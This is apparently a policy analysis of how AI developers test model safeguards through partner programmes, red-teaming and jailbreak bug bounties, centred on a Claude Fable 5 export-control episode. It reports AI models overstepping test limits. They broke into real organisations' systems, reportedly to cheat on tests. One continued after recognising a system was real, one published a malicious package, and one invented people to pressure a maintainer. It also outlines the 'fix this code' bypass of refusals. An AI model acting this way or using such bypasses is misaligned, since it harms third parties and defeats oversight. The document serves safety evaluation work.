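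The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on how the term is defined. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defines it strictly, as a jailbreak that lets the user work with the model as if the safeguards weren't there. AISI's jailbreak did not meet this definition because it was unreliable on long tasks. Three weeks after launch, Anthropic used a looser definition, a jailbreak that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A method that gets answers about both finding and exploiting flaws comes closer to meeting that definition, although Anthropic still did not count it as universal. Anthropic acknowledged in the launch announcement that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak.

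Anthropic expected its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. It hoped that any jailbreak would take long enough for its monitoring to catch the attacker. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks called such protections "speed bumps rather than barricades" in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. If the aim is delay, the time a tester needed is as informative as whether the tester succeeded. But AISI warned against using the hours its own testing took to measure Fable 5's strength, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks as it worked.

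### What a clean result proves

Testers who find nothing have still learned something about how common failures are. Suppose they would find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* an hour, with each hour independent of the others. Then, over *T* hours:

chance of finding none = e^(−*r* × *T*)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of finding no jailbreaks falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one jailbreak more than 95% of the time. Setting the formula for this chance equal to 0.05 gives *r* = −ln(0.05) / *T*, or about 3 / *T*.

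CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that by January 2026 testers had spent 1,700 hours on an earlier set of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. The upper bound on the rate of finding one is therefore 3 / 1,700, or about 0.0018 an hour, which is one every 567 hours. The true rate could be far lower, but the testing can't rule out a rate this high.

After a public release, users can quickly spend more than 567 hours trying to break a model. If a model has 100 million users and one in 100,000 spends two hours trying, they spend 2,000 hours in total. At the upper-bound rate of one success per 567 hours, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 97%. The testers made 198,000 attempts, so the upper bound per attempt is about one success in 66,000. That lower rate is less reassuring than it seems because an attacker with the right software can make attempts much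 faster than a person can.

The formula also assumes that every hour of testing has the same chance of producing a jailbreak, whereas testers build on what they have learned. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes a skilled team 100 hours of connected work. If fifty such teams each stop after 20 hours, they will find nothing in 1,000 hours of combined work, and the formula will put the rate below one every 333 hours. A single team that keeps going will find the jailbreak in 100 hours. AISI was still extending its partial jailbreak when Fable 5 came out, so it would probably have gained more from another day of work than it did from its first.

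Testers' skill also varies, as the results from AISI and 10a Labs suggest, and a new method can raise the rate for everyone. CNAS reports that AISI developed a more powerful kind of jailbreak in February 2026, a month after the 1,700 clean hours. When Trajectory Labs tried it on safeguards like Fable 5's, it got some answers to single questions but no universal jailbreak. Testing time also goes out of date whenever the developer changes the safeguards. The "thousands of hours" for Fable 5 do not give a reliable bound, because the total would combine work on different models by people of very different ability.

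### Deadlines, scope and publication

AISI called its work on Fable 5 "interim results from a compressed testing window", and Anthropic launched the model while that work was still under way. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had a similar complaint about its assessment of whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research. It thought the model probably could not, but wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic before it could be confident. A developer that fears a rival will release first has a reason to keep such tests short.

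The choice of tasks also limits what an exercise can show. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks and complete attacks, but the US government restricted Fable 5 three days after launch because of a narrow bypass reported by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic and the government evidently disagreed about which failures mattered, and more hours on Anthropic's tasks would not have settled that disagreement.

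Developers also have a lot of control over what the public learns. Anthropic reported in one sentence that US government researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Readers cannot tell from this how long the researchers had or what they tried. Anthropic did publish some unflattering findings, including AISI's jailbreak and METR's reservations. AISI publishes some of its own results, as it did with the ranges, which makes it a better check on a developer than a contractor whose report stays private.

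### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability. During training and testing, Mythos 5 produced more reasoning about graders and evaluations than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have changed its overall conclusions about the model's behaviour. It tested the model on real company code, and the model seemed unable to tell these tests from normal work. Staff who tried the model in their daily work saw little new or alarming behaviour, and monitoring of that use found no case of the model deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic still expects models' recognition of tests to become a bigger problem.

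Test awareness mostly casts doubt on failures in ability tests and on good behaviour during tests. It matters less when a model succeeds, because a model that completes a cyber range has the ability whether or not it recognises the test. It also matters less for a filter that runs separately from the model, which will work in much the same way during a test as after release.

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In one of Anthropic's exercises, Mythos 5 was on the real internet and correctly reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026, and published the package.

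### Tests that reached real systems

That was one of several incidents that became public in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models running with reduced safeguards had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the models did this to cheat on the test they were taking.

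Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) traces them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a contractor. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. In the most serious case, the fictional company they were supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Opus 4.7 broke into the real system, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and continued even after recognising that the system was real. In another run, a malicious package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside machines in about an hour. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed.

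Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so such a case is unlikely in any single test, but a company that runs this many tests can expect a few. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had also attacked a real website from an Irregular test environment. By late September, Infosecurity Magazine had counted four Anthropic cases and one disclosure from Meta.

AISI's own incident had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, ten of which included actions outside the limits of the test. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed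 the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and stopped it within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but in several cases people's alertness had prevented it.

AISI's test setup was partly to blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it could not succeed without breaking the limits. The instructions listed the networks it could attack but did not specify what it could do on the internet. However, the model also broke the limits in some runs where it had everything it needed to succeed.

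Testers remove safeguards and add realism to learn the worst a model could do, but both changes make accidents like these more likely and more damaging. AISI has decided to require testers to justify internet access each time, and to monitor tests while they run. It has also continued to study the behaviour in safer conditions, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

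### The advantages of commissioned testers

Supporters of red-team exercises can accept most of these criticisms and still reply that nobody else can do the same work. The public cannot switch off Fable 5's filters, so only testers with special access could have measured what a successful jailbreak would release. These testers can also get help from the developer's engineers. Anthropic has promised US government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and has said its technical staff will work with them. The same arrangement would address METR's complaint about time and information if Anthropic offered it to METR.

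The short deadlines matter less when the testers are highly skilled. AISI got past the launch safeguards on single questions in only a few hours. A developer that had relied on the 30 public jailbreaks would have launched believing that the safeguards blocked all such questions.

The best argument for these exercises is that they can produce results before anyone is exposed to risk. Trajectory Labs first developed its Firefox jailbreak against an earlier version of the safeguards, then needed five days to make it work on the launch version. Anthropic's pre-release improvements had therefore delayed a skilled team by five days, at no risk to the public. AISI had not finished its work on Fable 5 by launch day, so it lost this advantage. Anyone with an account could then attack the same safeguards, and AISI had to find a universal jailbreak before they did. According to Anthropic, nobody had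 found one as of 30 June.

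## What bug bounties show and miss

Once a model is public, anyone with an account can look for ways past its safeguards, and a bug bounty gives those people a reason to tell the developer what they find. How well it works depends on its scope, payment rule, standard of proof, legal protection and disclosure terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a standing bounty with these terms:

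- Entrants look for universal jailbreaks that get past the company's classifiers and produce detailed information about biological threats.
- Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new one, on a sliding scale.
- As proof, the jailbreak has to get answers to a set of harmful biology questions, which Anthropic shows only to entrants it has accepted. The company grades the answers for detail and accuracy with an internal rubric.
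- Entrants get free access to a version of the latest model and its classifiers, with permission to attack it. Without permission, probing for such answers would break the usage rules.
- Everyone signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Entrants may say that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed.

### Paying for results

A developer normally pays red-team contractors for their time, whether or not they find anything. In a bounty, it pays entrants only when they succeed, so it can involve many more people than it could afford to hire. Entrants also bring their own ideas about what to try.

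Anthropic ran a public challenge of this kind from 3 to 10 February 2025 to test an early version of its classifiers. At each of eight levels, entrants had to get Claude to answer a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single universal jailbreak. HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounties, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

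That comes to about $162 per entrant, or less than 20 cents a chat. A week of work by 339 contractors would have cost far more, and a smaller hired team might not have included the people who succeeded.

A bounty that nobody wins is harder to interpret than a red-team exercise that finds nothing. In a commissioned exercise, the developer knows roughly how long the testers worked. A bounty may have no winners because the safeguards are strong or because few capable people tried. The developer can count the chats on entrants' accounts, but outsiders usually can't.

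Capable people may have good reasons not to enter a bounty. Suppose it covers safeguards as strong as the earlier Anthropic set, for which the upper bound on the discovery rate was one universal jailbreak every 567 hours. Testers of similar skill would then earn at most about $62 an hour on average from a $35,000 prize. The true figure could be far lower, and most entrants would earn nothing. A specialist who could spend the same hours working for a developer as a contractor would probably do that instead.

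### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of narrower bounties. In July, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people to find one jailbreak that would make ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks, answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. In September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the challenge for a new model. The prompt had to work in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first entrant to clear all ten questions with one prompt and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts.

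In April 2026, OpenAI cut the number of questions to five for its GPT-5.5 bounty and kept the top prize at $25,000. It invited biology red-teamers it already trusted and considered applications from others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA.

On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. In the announcement, it did not report how many people had entered the earlier rounds or whether anybody had won. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded, or only because it wanted more entrants. The NDA prevents entrants from settling the question publicly, so the public learns very little from these bounties about whether the safeguards work.

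### The Fable 5 programme

In July 2026, after the US government had restricted Fable 5 over a reported bypass, Anthropic opened a different kind of programme on HackerOne, which accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of that model. It pays nothing, so it is strictly a disclosure programme and not a bounty, but its other terms are much more generous, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers.

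| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishing a finding | Restricted by the NDA | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed, once the timing is coordinated |
| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

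Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure on the company to show the government a credible process for cyber jailbreaks. That is plausible, though Anthropic may also consider a leaked biological jailbreak more dangerous than a leaked cyber one.

There appear to be no public figures on how many reports the Fable 5 programme has received or how serious they were, so the programme can't yet be compared with the 2025 challenge. When Anthropic promised a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, it did not also promise to publish totals.

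Independent testing is a rough substitute. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI tested four leading models in July and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000. But days later Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so a model that one organisation fails to jailbreak may still be jailbroken by someone with another method or a larger budget.

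### Grading a jailbreak

A developer that offers a bounty of "up to" a certain sum has to decide how much each jailbreak is worth, and researchers often disagree. In June 2026, for example, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information from public sources, as Kovacs reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek. Without an agreed scale for rating jailbreaks, there is no obvious way to settle such disputes.

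Ordinary software flaws have such a scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In the draft that Anthropic published in July, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four things:

1. Capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
2. Breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on.
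3. Ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
4. Discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and assigns level 0. Assessors may not lower the final level, but they may raise it if the scores understate the danger, for instance because a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in common software.

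A jailbreak's score for capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have scored highly, but it would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a very similar framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the forum's version has the same four components under slightly different names, each scored from zero to three. A three for capability gain means the jailbroken model is about as capable as it would be with no safeguards. A three for scope means one technique works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack,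 such as finding flaws and writing malware. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, so as of early December the industry still has no settled scale. The finished version will cover only cyber jailbreaks, whereas the paid bounties are for biology.

Both frameworks measure how urgently a developer should respond, which is a poor guide to how much it should pay. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work and a trusted reporter has kept it confidential, and it gets the maximum score if it is already public. If rewards followed the total score, a researcher would earn less for doing difficult work and keeping it confidential. A developer could avoid this by leaving discoverability out when it sets the reward.

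The four scores also leave out what the model is connected to. In *Explained*, Kumari cites Microsoft's view that severity depends on consequences, such as whether the jailbreak leads to unauthorised access. By that standard, a jailbreak is less serious in a chatbot than in an agent with access to a company's customer records.

0DIN, which runs a bounty covering several developers' models, already uses a score to decide which reports qualify. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

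score = 10 × (0.25 × share of developers affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × danger of the output)

Each part runs from 0 to 1. A jailbreak that gets the maximum for flexibility and danger but works on only one of five developers and one of ten models would score 6.65, and it would score 10 if it worked on all of them. This scoring suits a programme that serves the whole industry, but a single developer has less reason to pay extra for a jailbreak that also works on its competitors' models.

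### Whether it pays to report

A researcher who has found a jailbreak can report it, sell it or publish it. If money and reputation are all that matter, reporting is the best choice when:

chance of payment × bounty + reputation from reporting > value of selling or publishing, whichever is higher

Suppose the bounty is $35,000, but the researcher doesn't know how the developer will grade the jailbreak and puts the chance of full payment at 50%. The NDA prevents publication, so the reputational benefit of taking part is worth only $2,000. The expected value of reporting is then 0.5 × $35,000 + $2,000 = $19,500. If a criminal buyer offers $30,000, selling pays better.

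More predictable grading can encourage reporting more than a bigger prize does. In this invented example, raising the bounty to $50,000 would not be enough, because reporting would still be worth only $27,000. If the developer kept the bounty at $35,000 but published a clear rubric, so that the researcher became 90% sure of payment, reporting would be worth $33,500.

Anthropic's two programmes appeal to different people. The biology bounty pays, so it can attract researchers who might otherwise sell their findings, but it offers little to those who want recognition. The Fable 5 programme offers recognition after a delay but no money, which makes it a good alternative to publishing immediately but a poor alternative to selling.

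The calculation leaves out several practical factors. A dishonest researcher can sell a jailbreak first and report it afterwards. If a prize goes only to the first success, the second person to find a universal jailbreak may get nothing for reporting it. Many researchers would refuse to sell to criminals at any price, while others publish out of anger or to force a quick repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that companies' legal threats or broken promises can lead researchers to publish, and cite one who published six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

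Bounties are also least practical for the models that most need testing. Research involving one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. At $35,000 each, bounties for a hundred jailbreaks would cost $3.5 million. A developer in that position would do better to adopt the defences its competitors already use, then open a bounty once jailbreaks are hard to find.

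### Legal protection and secrecy

Researchers also need to know that a developer won't punish them for testing. Software companies often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. That promise may not cover jailbreaks, which many companies exclude from their security programmes. On HackerOne, the listing for Anthropic's earlier programme for software flaws marks the standard safe harbour as present but leaves a separate field for AI safe harbour empty. The listing therefore gives a cautious researcher no assurance about AI testing, though the empty field isn't a threat.

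The NDAs have a reasonable purpose, because publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help an attacker. That reason weakens after the fix, though the same technique may still work on another company's model. The terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties don't clearly let a researcher warn that other company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and tell governments and other affected developers.

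They would eventually hand the process to an independent clearinghouse that receives reports, grades them, alerts all affected companies at once and pays from a shared fund. The clearinghouse would be modelled on CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process. In June, CNAS also recommended that the US government collect jailbreak reports centrally and assess their severity.

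A clearinghouse would remove a conflict of interest, since a developer that has advertised strong safeguards embarrasses itself when it rates a jailbreak as severe. It would also put many of the most dangerous prompts in one place, where a single breach could expose them all.

### What entrants cannot test

Most bounties cover models and safeguards that are already public, so an attacker may find the same jailbreak first. But developers can choose to run a bounty earlier. Anthropic once ran one on classifiers it had not yet deployed, and its biology programme still occasionally does the same. Like a red-team exercise, such a bounty can find problems before release, but only people the developer admits can take part.

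Entrants normally work with the model's safeguards on, so a bounty could end with no winners even if the developer has badly underestimated what the model can do without those safeguards.

Limits on a bounty's scope exclude even more. If a programme pays only for answers to a list of biology questions, someone who finds a way to get chemical weapons instructions may have no suitable bounty to enter. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

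Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, which let them flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right that a full fix takes a long time, it would still benefit from knowing which methods work.

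### Machine-written reports

AI has made it easy to produce a report that looks worth paying for, and this has hurt ordinary software bounties. The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports it received in 2025 described a real vulnerability, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wanted to remove the financial incentive to send bad ones. False reports later dropped, but it is hard to tell how much ending the payments contributed, because models had also become much better at finding real bugs.

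Other programmes demand more proof. Anthropic pays nothing for a report on its own software unless the steps are detailed enough to reproduce the problem. This shifts more of the work to the sender, although a capable model can now supply a working demonstration too. 0DIN receives hundreds of submissions a month and sorts them with its scoring system. It has released the code to work with two common testing tools, so researchers can use the same scoring themselves.

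Jailbreak reports are easier to check in that the developer can rerun the prompt, but judging whether an answer about a pathogen is correct and dangerous still takes a specialist. OpenAI and Anthropic limit the number of biology reports by vetting entrants, but this also turns away some of the unknown people whose ideas are the main reason to run a bounty. The Fable 5 programme lets anyone submit, so it is more likely to receive many weak reports, though it offers no reward, which gives people less reason to send them.

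## The three methods compared on the Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic had used all three methods before it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Glasswing partners had worked with a model of the same class for two months, commissioned testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had invited outsiders to do the same through a bug bounty. Three days after the launch, the US government forced the model offline because of a bypass that Amazon had reported.

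### From launch to return

At launch, Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). According to Anthropic, the filters interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days so it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found the bypass while stress-testing the new release, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How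 Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not explain the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model.

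US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

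On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic was still negotiating Mythos 5 access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

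### The bypass

Amazon has not published its report. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes what the researchers did:

1. They took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted flaws.
2. They told three models, Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, to look for security flaws in it. Fable 5 would not.
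3. They asked the models to "fix this code" instead, and Fable 5 wrote patches.
4. In several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that tested the patches.

Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could make the same request to find weaknesses in someone else's software.

The government had reason to take this seriously. Anthropic itself had argued that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, and a small change of wording had got past some of those safeguards within two days. An official told Axios that other models on the market were not a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government also suspected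 a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with it.

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. All eight models it asked for the exploit produced it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company also said it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these requests a safety margin and believes Amazon's technique bypassed only the blocks within that margin.

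This is good evidence of what the bypass produced, but weaker evidence of what it might have produced. Amazon used code with known and planted flaws that less capable models could also find, so the test cannot show whether the same wording would have let Fable 5 find a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement describes no trial on harder code.

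A better test would ask Fable 5 to fix programs with flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses. If Fable 5 repaired as many of those flaws as Mythos 5 found, the bypass would have been serious. If it did no better than Opus 4.8, the government would have had much less to worry about.

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions. They knew from their own work that other models could find flaws and build exploits. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so the number of signatures is little evidence about its contents. Her reading is better evidence, although Anthropic chose her to review it. People familiar with Amazon's concern gave Axios a broadly similar account, saying it centred on getting Fable 5 to write proofs of concept, which demonstrate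 that a flaw is real.

The public does not have the report itself and does not know how many attempts the researchers made, how often they succeeded, which other companies called officials, or what those companies said. It is also unknown whether anyone used the technique to do harm. Kovacs reported that after another researcher claimed a jailbreak, Anthropic reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards.

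### What the new classifier changed

Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It published no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot weigh the added protection against the disruption to harmless work.

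A 99% block rate is less protective if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the block rate as 99.9%, which would raise the number of attempts to 693, but Anthropic claimed only "over 99%". Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks a prompt once will probably block it again. Dozens of blocked requests also give Anthropic more chances to notice the attacker. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

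In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders whose requests trip the classifier get the weaker Opus 4.8 for routine work, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos. Her second objection became weaker in October, when Anthropic let individuals apply for Mythos through its Cyber Verification Program. But a programmer who only occasionally fixes security flaws may not think it worth applying, and will still trip the classifier.

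### Why Amazon tested Fable 5

Amazon was one of Glasswing's launch partners and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its cloud division, AWS, had offered Mythos Preview to Glasswing participants since April (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026) and began selling Fable 5 in June (AWS, 2026). AWS also sells other companies' models. Any of these roles could have given Amazon a reason to test Fable 5's safeguards.

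Nolan reports that Politico quoted an unnamed source saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but she could not establish whether Amazon had acted on a request or on its own initiative. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, also found it unclear why Amazon ran the tests and when it first contacted Anthropic.

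A later statement by Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, suggests a link with the partner programme. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, she wrote that Amazon had worked with Anthropic and other Glasswing partners to refine the guardrails for Mythos-class models, and that Amazon's AI Red Team had helped improve Fable 5's protections. She did not say whether the June report came out of this work or whether the collaboration began before the launch, and she did not mention a testing contract.

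Nobody outside the companies and the government can say whether the report came from Amazon's partner role, a contract, a government request or independent research. Anyone with an ordinary account could have found the Fable 5 bypass. But the researchers also tested Mythos, which was not on general sale, so Amazon probably relied on its access as a partner or host for that comparison.

Uncertainty about Amazon's role limits what the case proves about the three methods. If Amazon was acting as a partner, the case shows that a partner programme can also find weaknesses in safeguards. If the government asked for the test, the test was closer to a red-team exercise that started after the launch. If Amazon acted alone, its report was like an unpaid bug bounty submission.

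### What the methods had shown before launch

Glasswing had shown that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws much faster than maintainers could patch them. The programme could not have shown whether Fable 5's filters worked, because partners were using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic protected mainly by limiting who had access. A few customers tried Fable 5 before the launch, but those quoted by Anthropic were mostly judging its coding, financial and legal work.

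The red-team exercises had already found a worse problem than the one Amazon found. Britain's AISI had used its partial jailbreak to get through several steps of some longer attacks, whereas Amazon's technique, by Anthropic's account, led only to routine defensive work. Anthropic mentioned AISI's progress in its launch announcement. The US government had run its own tests and did not object to the release, according to Axios' source close to the company. The government then acted on Amazon's finding, although it appears to have been the milder of the two.

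Anthropic's contractors might well have missed the bypass, since their job was to make the model carry out attacks such as writing ransomware. A contractor who noticed that Fable 5 would repair code it had refused to review might not have thought it worth reporting. This was a limit of the tasks Anthropic set, not of red-teaming in general, because a tester with a list of borderline requests could have found the bypass quickly.

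The bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. This result does not show how often entrants could find narrow jailbreaks like Amazon's, and Anthropic's announcement did not include a count of those.

### Would a different order have helped?

Anthropic could have given its Glasswing partners Fable 5, with the filters on, before the public release. Amazon found the bypass within two days of the launch, so a partner preview of a week or two would probably have revealed it.

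Such a preview need not have delayed public access much. If Amazon had found the bypass on the second day of a preview starting on 9 June, and the repair had taken the same 18 days as the real one (12 to 30 June), it would have been ready on 28 June, two days earlier. The public would have lost the three days of access it had in June, but customers would not have built work around a model that then disappeared, and partners could have kept using Mythos 5.

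However, this assumes that Anthropic would have fixed the bypass without government pressure. The company regarded the finding as minor, and a fix would annoy legitimate users, so it might reasonably have launched anyway. Officials could then have learned of the bypass from Amazon, just as they did in June.

An agreed way of grading jailbreaks would therefore have helped more than changing the order. Under the draft scale Anthropic published in July, a jailbreak is level 0 if it lets an attacker do no more than existing tools do. If the government had accepted this scale in advance, and agreed that weaker models could do the same things, it would have had no reason to shut down Fable 5.

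But Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and a company is unlikely to write a standard that its own recent launch would fail. Officials could also have scored the bypass higher, arguing that nobody had tried it on harder code. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be justified, but need a transparent process with clear rules. Such a process would have to define the levels and settle who scores a jailbreak and what evidence they need.

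The government could also have restricted the two models separately. Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5's filters, yet the order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were supposed to have fewer filters. Even the approved US organisations lost it for two weeks. In late June the government restored access in a more sensible order, selected defenders first, then the public. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

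### The methods side by side

The table describes each method in its usual form. Individual programmes vary, and the bounty on Fable 5, for example, ran before the launch.

| | Partner programme | Red-team exercise | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | Partners' own software and shared code | The model's abilities and its safeguards | Safeguards, within a stated scope |
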